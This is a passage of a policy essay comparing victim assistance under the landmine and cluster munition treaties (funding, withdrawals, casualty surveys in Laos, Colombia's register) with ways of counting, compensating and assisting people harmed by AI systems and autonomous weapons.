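Southeast Asia offers the closest comparison between countries inside and outside the treaties. Laos, Cambodia and Vietnam all have unexploded bombs from the wars of the 1960s and 1970s, but Laos has joined only the cluster munition treaty, Cambodia only the Mine Ban Treaty, and Vietnam neither. Suppose, using invented figures, that the share of amputees with a working artificial limb rose from 40% to 60% in Laos between 2010 and 2025, and from 50% to 75% in Vietnam. Laos would have gained five percentage points less than Vietnam, but not necessarily because of the treaty. Vietnam is richer and has a larger health system,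 so its services might have grown faster in any case. Laos may also have joined because its problem was so severe, which would make its progress slower regardless of the treaty.

Lebanon and South Sudan recently ratified the disability convention, so all twelve states with cluster munition victims now belong to it. This makes it even harder to tell whether an improvement in rehabilitation in one of these states is due to the cluster munition convention, the disability convention or something else.

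The principle that survivors should use the same services as everyone else makes the treaties' effect even harder to see. A government that follows it has no separate clinic for mine victims where patients could be counted. Tajikistan's one-stop shops serve people who need assistive devices for any reason. Sri Lanka gives grants according to poverty, so a mine victim who receives one is counted as a poor person.

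Ukraine shows that services can grow for reasons other than treaty duties. Its rehabilitation services have expanded quickly, with new clinics, a state programme and mobile prosthetics workshops. Since January 2025 it has also changed how doctors assess disability, following a series of corruption scandals. Russia's invasion created the demand for rehabilitation, and Ukraine would have needed prosthetists even without a treaty.

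Some effects are easier to trace to the treaties. Without them, governments probably would not have appointed officials for mine and cluster munition victims or written national plans for them. Sri Lanka's health ministry published rehabilitation guidelines in 2024 that mention landmine victims. El Salvador opened an institute for veterans and former fighters to civilians injured by mines, although domestic politics may have mattered as much as the treaties. The treaties have also given survivors a role in coordinating assistance. ICBL-CMC counts 15 mine treaty states where survivors were represented in this work in 2024, directly or through partner organisations. Governments were keen to report this participation but often did not say what it had changed.

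There is good evidence that the treaties produced plans and reports, moderate evidence that they sometimes influenced general health and disability policy, and very little evidence of how much survivors' lives improved. Having so little evidence after a quarter of a century is disappointing, but it doesn't show that the duties failed, since services may have improved in ways that nobody measured.

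Researchers could learn more by studying particular services. If Tajikistan opens its one-stop shops district by district, they could compare survivors in the districts that got one early with those still waiting. This would test the shops rather than the treaty, but governments considering a duty of assistance also need to know which services work. Before any new duty on AI harms begins, governments could record how long people wait to get a wrong benefit decision reversed, since nobody collected comparable figures for mine survivors in 1997.

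### States that leave

By the spring of 2026, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had left the Mine Ban Treaty, the first states to do so. They cited the threat to their security after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 (UN News, 2025). Lithuania had already left the cluster munition treaty on 6 March 2025, becoming the first state to leave a humanitarian treaty that bans a whole class of weapons.

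Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined the Mine Ban Treaty at around the same time, bringing membership to 162 (MAG, *2026 Landmine Monitor out now*, 2026). For victims, Lebanon's decision may matter more than the five departures, because Lebanon has many people injured by explosive weapons and none of the five is among the states with significant numbers of mine victims. Survivors in Finland or Poland also keep their rights under the disability convention and can use a well-funded health service.

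A wealthy state that withdraws from the treaty is no longer bound by its promise to help victims in other countries. If the state then lays mines, the people they injure will have no claim to its help under the treaty, though they may have one under the state's own laws.

Ukraine's position is more serious for victims because the country has many of them. Article 20 of the Mine Ban Treaty prevents a state from completing its withdrawal while it is at war. Ukraine has instead argued that it can suspend certain obligations during the conflict, which the Monitor's researchers dispute. There is no sign that Ukraine intends to stop treating survivors. But if one government can set aside the ban in wartime, another could try to use the same reasoning to set aside assistance, just when the number of injured people is rising.

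The duty to assist victims can therefore end while they still need care. Either treaty lets a state leave on six months' notice in peacetime, but Amina, the injured goat herder, will need care for the rest of her life. The five governments left the mine treaty because they wanted to be free to use mines. Leaving also ended their treaty duty to assist victims, although none of them had objected to it. Negotiators of a treaty on dangerous AI systems could avoid this by putting the care of injured people in a separate agreement, or by requiring each state to write it into its own law. A parliament could still repeal such a law, but it would have to do so openly and for reasons that concerned the victims.

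## Who pays for assistance and how steady the money is

The state where victims live owes them help, but much of the money recorded as victim assistance comes from other governments, which can stop paying at any time without leaving a treaty.

### Three sources of money

Suppose Amina's care costs $6,000 in the first year after her accident. A public hospital spends $3,000 from its ordinary budget on her surgery. A charity with a grant from a foreign government spends $2,500 on her artificial hand and the training to use it. Her country's mine action authority spends $500 on assessing her needs and referring her to services. Statistics on victim assistance would probably include the charity's $2,500 and might include the authority's $500, but they would almost certainly miss the hospital's $3,000.

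The authority's money comes from the national budget for mine action, which covers clearing land, teaching people to avoid explosives and assisting victims. ICBL-CMC identified 26 affected states and one other area that together spent at least $306.3 million of their own money on mine action in 2024. Little of this seems to reach victims directly. Many states mainly fund the authority's own staff and running costs. Colombia, which gives an unusually clear breakdown, spent about $1.4 million on its mine action office and $0.2 million on victim assistance.

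These budgets are not very steady either. Cambodia's fell from $30.4 million in 2023 to $2 million in 2024, although the government had said it would spend about $30 million each year. Outsiders often cannot follow such changes because few governments report them. Only six of the 32 states in the Mine Ban Treaty that still have mined land to clear included their own spending in their treaty reports for 2024.

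Foreign governments fund the charity through voluntary grants. Both weapons treaties require states "in a position to do so" to help, but neither sets an amount, so a donor can halve its grants without violating either treaty.

The hospital's money comes from ordinary public spending on health, disability and welfare. This may well be the largest of the three sources, at least in countries with a working health service, but nobody adds it up. The treaties encourage this spending, since survivors are meant to use the same services as everyone else. A hospital that treats 40 mine victims among 20,000 patients has no reason to calculate their costs separately.

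### What donors gave

International donors provided $761 million for mine action in 2024, according to ICBL-CMC. They earmarked $36.4 million, or 5%, for victim assistance, and 75% went to clearing land, sometimes combined with other work. Funding for victim assistance was 23% lower than the $47 million given in 2023, while total international funding fell 5%.

The $36.4 million earmarked worldwide comes to about $8,400 for each of the 4,325 people whom the Monitor recorded as injured in 2024. That might cover surgery and a first artificial limb in many countries, but it leaves nothing for people injured earlier, and artificial limbs need replacing. ABC News' *Donor fatigue guts demining in Asia, as active conflicts draw away funding* (2026) reports that leftover explosives have killed roughly 90,000 people in Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam since the wars there and wounded almost twice as many.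 If 100,000 of the wounded are still alive, the $36.4 million would give each of them $364 a year, with nothing left for survivors in other countries.

Donors give most of the money to a few countries, whether or not those countries have joined the treaties. Afghanistan, Syria, Ukraine and Yemen received 66% of it. Syria, which belongs to neither treaty, received $10.9 million, more than any other country. Most mine-affected countries received no direct international funding for victim assistance, including Chad, which belongs to both treaties. Chad's only international mine action funding in 2024, about $400,000, paid for the emergency response to an explosion at an army ammunition depot.

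MAG finds that international support is going increasingly to a handful of countries with active conflicts, while other badly contaminated countries receive far less. There are good reasons to send money to countries at war, where people are being injured now and hospitals are under attack. But a survivor injured years ago in Chad needs a prosthetic leg as much as one injured recently in Syria does. The treaties' rule that differences in treatment should be based only on needs applies within a country, not between countries.

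A few governments also supply most of the money. Germany gave 42% of the earmarked assistance in 2024, and Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and Japan together gave another 34%. Kim Berg, an editor who writes on development, reports that Germany cut its foreign ministry's humanitarian budget by more than half in 2025. That budget pays for German mine clearance abroad. If German spending on victims had also fallen by half, the world total would have dropped by about a fifth because of a decision that probably had little to do with mine victims.

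*Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), an article in the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, reports from the 2026 edition of the Monitor that spending on mine action reached $1.1 billion in 2025, about 5% more than the year before. That total includes affected states' own spending, so it could have risen even if donors gave less. Victims again received 5% of the international money, which would be $38 million if donors gave about as much as in 2024. The number of people recorded as injured rose to 4,930, so this would be about $7,700 for each newly injured person, some $700 less than in 2024.

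### What the earmarked figure misses

The $36.4 million is too low in some respects and too high in others. Donors put about $375 million into programmes that combined clearance with other activities, which could include help for survivors. If 3% of this reached survivors, it would add about $11 million to the total. However, $11.4 million of the earmarked money went to projects that combined victim assistance with risk education, which teaches people to recognise and avoid explosives. Nobody knows how much of that paid for care.

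Changes in record-keeping make it harder to compare years. Donors left $236.7 million unassigned to a specific kind of work in 2023, but only $61.1 million in 2024. Some of the rise in clearance spending in 2024 may therefore reflect better labelling. The fall in victim assistance funding is harder to explain this way, since better labelling should have raised that figure too. South Korea probably gave money for victims in Southeast Asia in 2024, but the Monitor doesn't have the amount.

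Many donors say they also help victims through general development and disability programmes. They have a reasonable case, because earmarking money for mine survivors can push charities to set up the separate services that the treaties discourage. ICBL-CMC replies that there is little evidence this broader funding consistently reaches victims, especially in remote areas, and recommends earmarking so that people can track the money.

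Both arguments have merit, and the choice may depend on the country. General funding makes sense where survivors can get to a health service. Elsewhere, a general grant to the health ministry may never pay for anything a survivor can use. A donor could avoid some of the trade-off by funding general services and requiring them to record how many survivors they treat.

A government that promised care for people harmed by AI systems would face the same problem. It could help patients like Marek by paying for more therapists in the public health service, but it could not easily show how much it had spent on those patients.

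### The American freeze and the Lao project

The United States belongs to neither treaty, yet it has been the largest donor to mine action, giving 35% of international funding from 2020 to 2024. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a 90-day freeze on foreign aid, and officials later ended some programmes. *Landmine casualties hit 4-year high, driven by conflicts in Syria, Myanmar* (Le Poidevin, 2025) reports that programmes closed in Afghanistan, Iraq, Yemen, Colombia, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe. Ruth Bottomley, who leads the Monitor's funding research, told UN News that the freeze had exposed the danger of "dependence on a few major donors".

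The 23% fall in 2024 came before the American funding freeze. Direct American grants for victims were small compared with Germany's, so the freeze probably did more damage to survivors through broader American programmes. Laos was among the places most exposed to it. In 2024 the United States provided $23.6 million of the $32.6 million that Laos received for mine action. Donors assigned about $30.6 million of the total to clearing cluster munitions and $0.9 million to risk education, leaving roughly $1 million for everything else, including victims. The main long-term project assisting survivors ended when American funding did.

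American aircraft dropped most of the cluster munitions in Laos, so through the project the country that caused the harm voluntarily paid for some of it. Charles Ray, a former American ambassador to Cambodia, told the Associated Press that by funding demining the United States had shown that "we can also help nations rebuild". Such voluntary aid did a lot of good over many years, but when Washington stopped paying, Laos had no legal claim to the money and still owed its survivors care.

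Some funding has returned. American support for demining in Cambodia has restarted, and on 3 February 2026 Congress passed budgets that increased funding for clearance. HALO Trust's *Historic funding for humanitarian demining programs* (2026) calls the gains significant. Clearance teams can resume work after an interruption, although a mine may injure someone in the meantime. Interrupting a patient's care often does more harm. A child who outgrows an artificial leg while the workshop is closed may stop walking, and may have left school by the time it reopens.

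The way donors pay makes interruptions in assistance more likely. In 2024 international charities received 67% of international mine action money, while national authorities received 5% directly and local charities 2%. Donors have practical reasons to fund large charities, which can start work quickly and account for what they spend. But when a grant ends, the charity may dismiss its local staff, and the ministry that owes the assistance has neither the staff nor the budget to take over.

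### Trust funds under the treaties

A trust fund pools grants from several donors and lets one body decide where the money goes. It could help a country like Chad, which no large donor has chosen to support. It could also soften sudden cuts. If three donors each give $10 million a year and the fund keeps $10 million in reserve, one donor can leave and the fund can still spend $30 million the next year, which gives clinics a year to find other money.

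The UN has had a voluntary trust fund for mine action for decades, but most donors prefer to choose their own projects. The United Nations Mine Action Service, which manages the fund, received about $28.2 million in 2024 through it and four others, less than 4% of international funding. A Slovenian fund formerly called the International Trust Fund for Demining and Mine Victims Assistance, whose name no longer mentions demining or victims, received $7.7 million from four donors that year.

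States in the Mine Ban Treaty are considering a new fund that would help states clear mined land but would not assist victims. Their action plan for 2025 to 2029 raises the possibility, and in 2025 they set up a working group, chaired by Norway, to study whether it is feasible. In December 2025 the ICBL, the landmine campaign within ICBL-CMC, backed the idea and was still waiting for the results of the study. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the fund had opened.

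In Vienna in 2022, the States Parties to the nuclear ban treaty adopted an action plan that committed them to discuss an international trust fund for countries affected by the use or testing of nuclear weapons. A working group led by Kazakhstan and Kiribati, where nuclear tests harmed people, discussed the idea. States did not create the fund at their meeting in March 2025, and it was still a proposal ahead of their first review conference, due to end in New York on 4 December 2026. The states that tested the weapons have not joined the treaty, so the most obvious contributors would have no duty to pay into the fund.

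Pooling money does not increase the total available. Contributions to all these funds are voluntary, so a government that is cutting its aid budget can cut its contribution to a trust fund as easily as its grant to a charity.

### What a levy would change

Some governments have dealt with that weakness by legally requiring an industry to pay, as the vaccine and oil funds do. The same could work for AI. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects its recent sales over a full year, was about $50 billion. A levy of 0.1% on that would raise $50 million a year, more than donors earmarked in total for mine and cluster munition victims in 2024. If the company passed on the whole cost, a $20 monthly chatbot subscription would rise by two cents.

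The levy's main advantage is that its income would not depend on yearly decisions about aid. According to incomplete records, American funding for mine action fell by 36% between 2023 and 2024, even before the freeze. Income from the levy would fall that far only if the company's sales fell by 36% or legislators changed the law. Because the levy applies to sales, not profits, a company would owe it even while losing money, as many AI companies do.

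A levy also answers part of the complaint that countries of the Global South made about the nuclear treaty. The industry whose products cause the harm would pay for assistance, so the victim's government would not have to fund it from its own taxes or ask for help abroad. A levy would still fall short of reparation, because a company that pays the same rate as its competitors admits nothing about what its own product did. A flat rate would also fail to reward careful companies.

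Fifty million dollars would not even cover the €60 million in payments from the earlier example of chatbot users with psychosis. Income from a levy also depends on sales, not on the number of people injured. If sales stay flat and the number of people injured doubles, each person gets half as much. The oil funds avoid this by charging contributors more after a large spill. A levy for AI could do the same, though companies would then find their costs harder to predict.

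A levy on AI revenue would cause disputes over what counts as revenue. A developer that sells $10 billion of services a year through a cloud company that keeps $2 billion might report either $10 billion or $8 billion in sales. At a rate of 0.1%, the difference is $2 million a year. Models that are free to download would raise little or no money, though they can cause harm too. A bank that builds its own scoring system would pay nothing unless the levy covered companies that use AI as well as those that sell it.

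The hardest question is where the money would go. Suppose a chatbot company earns $20 million a year in a poor country. A 0.1% levy collected there would raise $20,000, enough for a few counsellors at most. A levy collected in the United States on the company's worldwide revenue would raise far more, but Congress would probably want to spend it on Americans. Sharing it according to need would take an agreement between governments. The poorest countries would again depend on richer ones, though perhaps less than mine-affected states do now, because the agreement could fix each country's share in advance.

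A health ministry could also take the new money and cut its own spending by the same amount. If a levy paid $5 million towards mental health services and the ministry withdrew $5 million, patients would be no better off. A law can require that levy money be added to existing budgets, but enforcing it means knowing what the ministry would otherwise have spent, and few governments keep good enough records to prove a breach.

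Training a prosthetist or a psychologist takes years, and a ministry is unlikely to create permanent posts with a grant that may end within a year. With ten years of predictable income, it could hire specialists and keep them, though it would still have to find the people they should help.

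## How victims are found and counted

When a mine explodes, somebody usually hears it, and neighbours carry the injured person to a clinic. A nurse, a police officer or a village chief writes down what happened. In many affected countries a mine action authority gathers these reports in a national database and adds accidents that clearance teams and charities hear about. This misses anyone whose injury is never reported. Some governments have therefore sent people from village to village to ask who has been hurt. These surveys find far more victims, but they cost more and their results soon go out of date.

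### The annual count

Every year the Monitor combines national records with United Nations figures, media reports and other data on armed conflict. It counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, 10% more than in 2024, according to MAG. Syria accounts for most of the increase. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,602 casualties there, up from about 1,000 the year before, as people went home after the fall of the Assad government.

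The total is a minimum, and it can change a lot as researchers find more sources. In June 2026, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026) listed 745 casualties in Myanmar, based only on data from UNICEF, the UN children's agency. By November the figure was 1,891. UNICEF's latest figure, 487 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026 (*Myanmar Landmine and Explosive Ordnance Incidents Information*, 2026), is probably also far too low because it comes from UNICEF alone.

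Some differences between counts come from definitions. Nigeria reported 577 mine casualties for 2025, while the June data had 296. The Monitor counts only people hurt by devices that a person or vehicle set off, but about a third of the incidents behind Nigeria's figure were air strikes and artillery fire. If those incidents caused a third of the casualties, removing them would leave about 385, still well above 296.

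Two counts can also agree and both be too low. For Ukraine in 2024, ICBL-CMC counted 293 casualties and the UN human rights office counted 283. For Yemen, the Monitor's total was within a few casualties of another project's. ICBL-CMC takes this agreement as a sign that the systems share the same weaknesses, not as confirmation that the totals are right.

Researchers can compare the names on two casualty lists, not just the totals, to estimate how many people both lists missed. Suppose a hospital lists 200 casualties, the police list 150, and 100 people appear on both lists. The police have found half of the hospital's patients, so they have probably found about half of all casualties, which makes the true total about 300. The two lists together name only 250 people, so about 50 are on neither. This works only if being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. If the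 police copied half their names from the hospital, the estimate would be too low.

Even a complete count would give little information about what victims need. In 2024 the Monitor counted 6,279 people but did not know the sex of 2,596 or the age group of 2,208. A clearance team can still use such records because they show where the explosives are, but a prosthetist needs to know which leg a person lost, whether they are still growing and where they live now. The annual count covers only new casualties, while services must also cover survivors from earlier years.

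### Laos: a survey of every village

Laos has tried to count its victims and track their needs. When the National Regulatory Authority, the government office that coordinates work on unexploded ordnance, began operating in 2006, it had two incomplete sources, a 1997 survey that covered about half the population and the records of clearance teams, which worked in nine provinces and mostly in the dry season.

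The authority decided to start again. Boddington and Chanthavongsa's *National Survey of UXO Victims and Accidents Phase 1* describes how enumerators visited 9,066 of the country's 9,583 villages in 2008, some a day's walk away. They asked village chiefs and elders about accidents, then filled in a form for each casualty. If the person had died, they questioned relatives or witnesses.

The survey recorded 50,136 people killed or injured since 1964, but the planners had budgeted for 30,000 at most. It found more than 260 casualties a year between 1999 and 2007, while clearance teams had recorded an average of 115. The survey cost about $264,000, not counting some staff, or roughly $5 for each casualty. That is cheap for information a government can use for decades, although much of it relies on other people's memories of events more than thirty years earlier.

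The survey report uses the cluster munition treaty's broad definition of a victim, which includes affected families and communities, but its forms record only people whom an explosion killed or injured. If each of the 50,136 people recorded had four close relatives, about 200,000 more people would count as victims under that definition, and the database would list none of them as victims. The omission matters most for the families of the 29,410 people who died, because a charity cannot find them through a survivor. ICBL-CMC has no substantial data on indirectly affected people anywhere in the world.

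There are practical reasons for leaving out people harmed indirectly. An enumerator can see a missing hand, but would have to judge whether a cousin is poor because of the accident. Boddington and Chanthavongsa note that a definition covering all harm from unexploded ordnance, not only harm from accidents, would have included a much larger share of the Lao population.

### Tracking what survivors need

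The Lao authority later set up a Survivor Tracking System to record needs as well as injuries. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Casualties and Victim Assistance* (2017) reports that it held 8,918 profiles in ten provinces. The government had estimated in 2012 that about 15,000 survivors were alive, so the system covered perhaps 60% of them. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Lao PDR* describes a more recent tool, developed by an American-funded project, for assessing the needs of all disabled people. The tool fits the principle of not separating survivors from other disabled people, but it depended on a foreign grant.

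The authority counted 212 people killed or injured between 2020 and 2024, about 42 a year. JSI interviewed 50 of the survivors, 32 adults and 18 children, for *Antecedents, Accidents, and Impacts* (2025). Only six of the adults and none of the children had received rehabilitation. Unemployment among the adults had risen from 6% before their accidents to 31% after, and just one had received help with earning a living. None reported receiving a disability benefit, and the local officials JSI interviewed were unsure how a survivor could get proof of disability.

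Not every survivor needs rehabilitation, and the sample is small. But JSI warns that people in Laos tend to avoid criticising government support, so the real situation may be worse. The authority supplied the national figures and worked closely with the researchers, so it probably already knew about most of these survivors, and their problem was that nobody was responsible for going back to them.

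JSI recommends that someone follow up each survivor regularly and refer them to new services as their needs change. The Star's *Laos prepares to lead international review of Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2025) reports 16 people injured in 2025 up to early December, and one social worker could handle more than that. The thousands of survivors injured in earlier years would need many more staff. Lao PDR (2026) lists new national standards on reporting accidents, assisting victims and managing information, which the authority's board endorsed in December 2025, but the visits would still need funding.

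### Colombia's register

In Colombia, victims mostly have to come forward themselves. Law 1448 of 2011 created a single register for victims of the armed conflict. The register now lists nearly ten million people, most of them displaced by the fighting. Mine victims are a small minority. The government has recorded roughly 12,000 since 1990, more than half of them soldiers and police officers.

A victim makes a declaration to a public official, such as the municipal ombudsman. The government's Victims Unit then checks it against other records and decides whether to register her. Officials must presume that she is acting in good faith, and she needs only basic proof of the harm. Registration gives her access to a wider range of help than the weapons treaties promise, including compensation. ICBL-CMC reported that the assistance system had 20 coordination mechanisms by 2024 and that the authorities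 had taken steps to include every child and adolescent mine victim. It also reported that reaching rural areas and keeping the system funded remained difficult.

The eligibility rules exclude many people. The harm must have happened on or after 1 January 1985 and be connected to the armed conflict. People harmed earlier can receive symbolic reparation but no money. The law excludes victims of ordinary crime, and most members of illegal armed groups unless they left as minors. A farmer's eligibility after stepping on a mine may therefore depend on whether an official considers the group that laid it part of the conflict or an ordinary criminal gang.

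Deadlines exclude other victims. As first passed, the law gave people four years to declare older harms and two years to declare new ones, with more time for anyone prevented by circumstances beyond their control. Someone living under the control of the armed group that hurt her may be too frightened to declare the harm, and someone in a remote village may not know the register exists.

Unlike the Lao survey, the register includes many people who were not injured themselves, such as the partners and close relatives of people who were killed. They have a reason to register because it may bring them money. The Lao enumerators found people who had never asked for help, but being listed in the survey did not entitle anyone to it.

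### Databases of AI incidents

No government has tried to list everyone harmed by AI systems, and neither method would transfer easily. Amina knows that an explosion took her hand, but a woman rejected by a hiring tool may get a polite email or no reply and assume that another candidate was better. She would then have nothing to report to an enumerator.

The nearest equivalents to the Monitor are public collections of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, takes submissions from anyone, and its editors check them against published reports. It had more than 1,000 incidents by 2025. Each entry names the alleged developer and user of the system and the people it harmed, though often only as a group. The entry for Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, which marked down women's applications, lists the harmed party only as female applicants.

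Volunteers maintain the AIAAIC repository, which covers controversies over algorithms and automation as well as AI. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) used it for *What Comes After Harm?* because it offered more breadth and detail than similar resources, and analysed all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses software to search the world's news for AI incidents and group articles about the same event. Its monitor has found thousands of events since 2014, but software can misread a story, and editors have not checked each event as they do in the AI Incident Database.

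All three rely heavily on news reports. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their data may overrepresent high-profile cases and miss less visible harms. A journalist is more likely to write about a celebrity deepfake than about a benefit claimant whose payment stopped. The Monitor also uses media reports, but the survivors it misses still know they were hurt. If no one notices that a scoring system is biased, the people it harms may not know they were harmed, and journalists may have nothing to report.

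These databases also count events, not people. Suppose a recruitment company's software wrongly rejects 10,000 of a million applicants. The databases would record this as one incident, the same as an injury to one person, and only if a reporter found out. A rising total could mean more harm, more use of AI or more journalists covering it, so it would be a poor basis for deciding how much money a compensation fund needs.

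The entries are more useful for learning what happened after an incident became public. Xiao and colleagues used a language model to sort the responses, and it agreed with human coders on 87% of the actions they checked. Those responsible made some kind of statement in 51% of cases, but only 6% of cases mentioned compensation. Confidential settlements would make the true share of compensated cases higher, but cases that never reached the news probably make it lower, since companies rarely compensate people who don't know they have been harmed.

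### What companies must report

New laws require some AI companies to report incidents to governments, and these reports could uncover harms that journalists miss. The widest duty is in the EU's AI Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to tell a market surveillance authority about a serious incident, normally within 15 days of learning of it, or ten if someone has died. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a credit system that illegally discriminated would count even if it injured nobody.

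The reporting duty works only if the provider knows about the harm. A bank may notice nothing odd about its loan refusals, and the firm that built its scoring system may never see them. Like the right to an explanation, the duty covers only high-risk systems, so it is unlikely to reach lending and hiring before December 2027. The authority can investigate once it receives a report, but the Act does not require the company to name the victims or write to them.

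American state laws are narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include losing control of a model in a way that kills or injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The developer must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies and describe it briefly, but does not have to identify or count the people hurt.

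From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, and a similar law in Illinois takes effect at the same time. All three laws are mainly about preventing disasters. They would probably not cover an incident like Marek's breakdown, and certainly not the refused borrower's case.

The EU's data protection law already offers governments a better model. A company that loses control of personal data must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours roughly how many people are affected. If the breach puts those people at high risk, the company must tell them too. A similar rule for AI incidents would require companies to estimate how many people a faulty system had harmed and contact those they could identify. This rule would give companies another reason not to look for faults, so regulators would also need powers to test systems themselves.

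### Telling people

The simplest way to help people recognise a harm is to tell them when software has played a part in a decision. New York City requires employers to tell candidates that they use automated hiring tools and to publish audits of them. Xiao and colleagues point out that the law doesn't require employers to act on what an audit finds. Many may not publish one. A 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 of them and notices from 13. Few candidates therefore learned anything from these disclosures, but the low numbers don't prove widespread lawbreaking, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers their tools.

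Giving people the reasons for a decision may be more useful than telling them that AI was involved. Under American credit law, a lender that refuses an application must generally give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. An applicant refused for missed payments who has never missed one knows something is wrong, whether a computer or a clerk made the mistake. Reasons are less useful for detecting discrimination. A woman rejected for "insufficient experience" cannot see that the tool accepted men with the same experience.

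The AI Act will require organisations to tell people when a high-risk system is used to make or assist decisions about them, but this duty is also postponed to December 2027. A line in the small print saying that a company "may use automated tools" would do little good, since people would see it everywhere and ignore it.

### Decision logs

Victims would not have to discover the harm themselves if organisations kept good records. For example, a lender that stored the data, model version and score for each of 100,000 applications might learn a year later that one version had treated missing tax records as unpaid debts. It could rerun the affected applications with the error corrected, find perhaps 1,900 people it should have accepted, and write to them. Government records have allowed something like this in some benefit scandals.

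This is better than anything available to the Lao enumerators, who had to rely on memory. But it only works if the organisation keeps the right data for long enough. The AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, unless other laws require longer. In this example the lender could legally have deleted its logs before anyone found the error. Keeping them for years is also risky, because a log of rejected borrowers contains sensitive information that someone could steal or misuse.

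Identifying victims from logs also requires knowing what the right decision would have been. A missing tax record has one correct treatment, but the biased hiring tool could be made fairer in many ways. If the employer reran the 800 rejected women's applications, each fairer version might pick a different 100 women to interview. The logs can therefore show that women as a group lost out, but not which of them did.

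### Open claims periods

If no usable records survive, an organisation or fund can announce what went wrong and invite anyone who may have been affected to claim within a set time. Colombia did something similar for the conflict, as did the oil fund and the ship's insurer when they opened a claims office in the Philippines. Former job applicants may find it harder to claim than a fishing community that knows oil has stopped it working, because they may not remember which companies rejected them.

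Few people respond even when they receive a letter. In the American consumer class actions that the Federal Trade Commission studied in 2019, a median of 9% of notified people filed a claim. Those who file may not be the ones who lost most, because forms are easier for people with time, good records and confidence in dealing with officials. An organisation that can already identify victims should therefore pay them or reverse its decision without waiting for a claim.

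The time limit for claims should start when people learn of the error, as with the EU's three-year limit for product claims, not when the bank refused the loan. For people the bank cannot contact, the period would have to start with a public announcement and last longer. Local organisations would also have to help them claim, much as village leaders in Laos help survivors with paperwork and referrals.

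## Victim assistance in a treaty on autonomous weapons

In war, the army that fired often has the only records from which an injured person could learn what hit her. This is especially true of autonomous weapons systems, which select and engage targets without further human action once someone activates them. A drone might circle over a town, compare its camera images with a stored profile of an army truck, and dive at whatever matches.

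Autonomous weapons are the use of AI closest to the subject of the landmine and cluster munition treaties. They cause physical injuries, and their victims need surgery and artificial limbs. Governments have discussed rules for these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. Drafters could copy the assistance article of the cluster munition treaty almost word for word, but the leading campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons have asked for other things.

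### What campaigners propose

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), a joint report with Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, lists the right to remedy among six human rights obligations and principles that autonomous weapons threaten. Under that right, states must prosecute gross violations of human rights law and serious violations of the laws of war, and provide reparation. If software chose the target, a court might be unable to convict anyone, because the operator could neither predict nor understand what the machine did. Lawsuits against the programmers would face other legal obstacles.

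Human Rights Watch treats this gap as a reason to prevent the harm. The three main obligations in its proposed treaty are to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, ban systems that lack such control or that target people, and regulate all other systems so that people stay in control of them. None of these obligations would help someone already injured by a weapon.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of some 270 organisations that Human Rights Watch co-founded, takes a similar position. Its *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns that victims would struggle to obtain a remedy, but calls only for prohibitions and human control. In March 2026 the coalition commented on the accountability section of the UN draft, where a duty to victims would fit most naturally. The coalition's *Statement on Box V* (2026) asks governments to keep the measures that help users understand their weapons,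 but requests nothing for the injured.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, a phrase taken from the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. The paper's recommended additions do not include that treaty's sentence on assisting victims, which the ICRC had supported in Brussels.

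The advocacy group Article 36, which wants new agreements on weapons generally to include assistance duties, suggests that governments identify the rights a weapon has most affected and organise help around them. If a drone attacked someone because its software misread his clothes or skin colour, those rights would include equal treatment as well as health, and he would need an explanation of the attack along with physiotherapy.

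A civilian injured in an attack may be owed assistance even when she has no right to remedy. Suppose a drone attacks an army truck and a fragment severs the leg of a passer-by, Salma. The laws of war allow some incidental harm to civilians if it is not excessive compared with the military advantage. If the attack was lawful, Salma would have no right to remedy as Human Rights Watch describes it, because nobody violated the law. She would still be a victim under a definition like the one in the cluster munition treaty, and her own government would owe her care. If the attack was unlawful, remedy would offer her more than assistance, including compensation and the prosecution of those responsible.

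One likely reason campaigners have not pressed for assistance is that they hope to stop these weapons before many people are hurt. Another is that autonomous weapons have no group of known survivors comparable to the landmine and cluster munition survivors who argued for themselves in Brussels and Oslo.

### What the UN draft contains

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and a separate protocol for each kind of weapon it regulates. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts drew up elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

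The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft, defines lethal autonomous weapons as combinations of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. According to its accountability section, people and states remain responsible for their decisions because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. The draft would also require states to have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the laws of war.

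The draft has no clause on assisting, compensating or informing victims. An army could investigate the strike that injured Salma and file a report without contacting her. If it saw no sign of a violation, it would not have to investigate.

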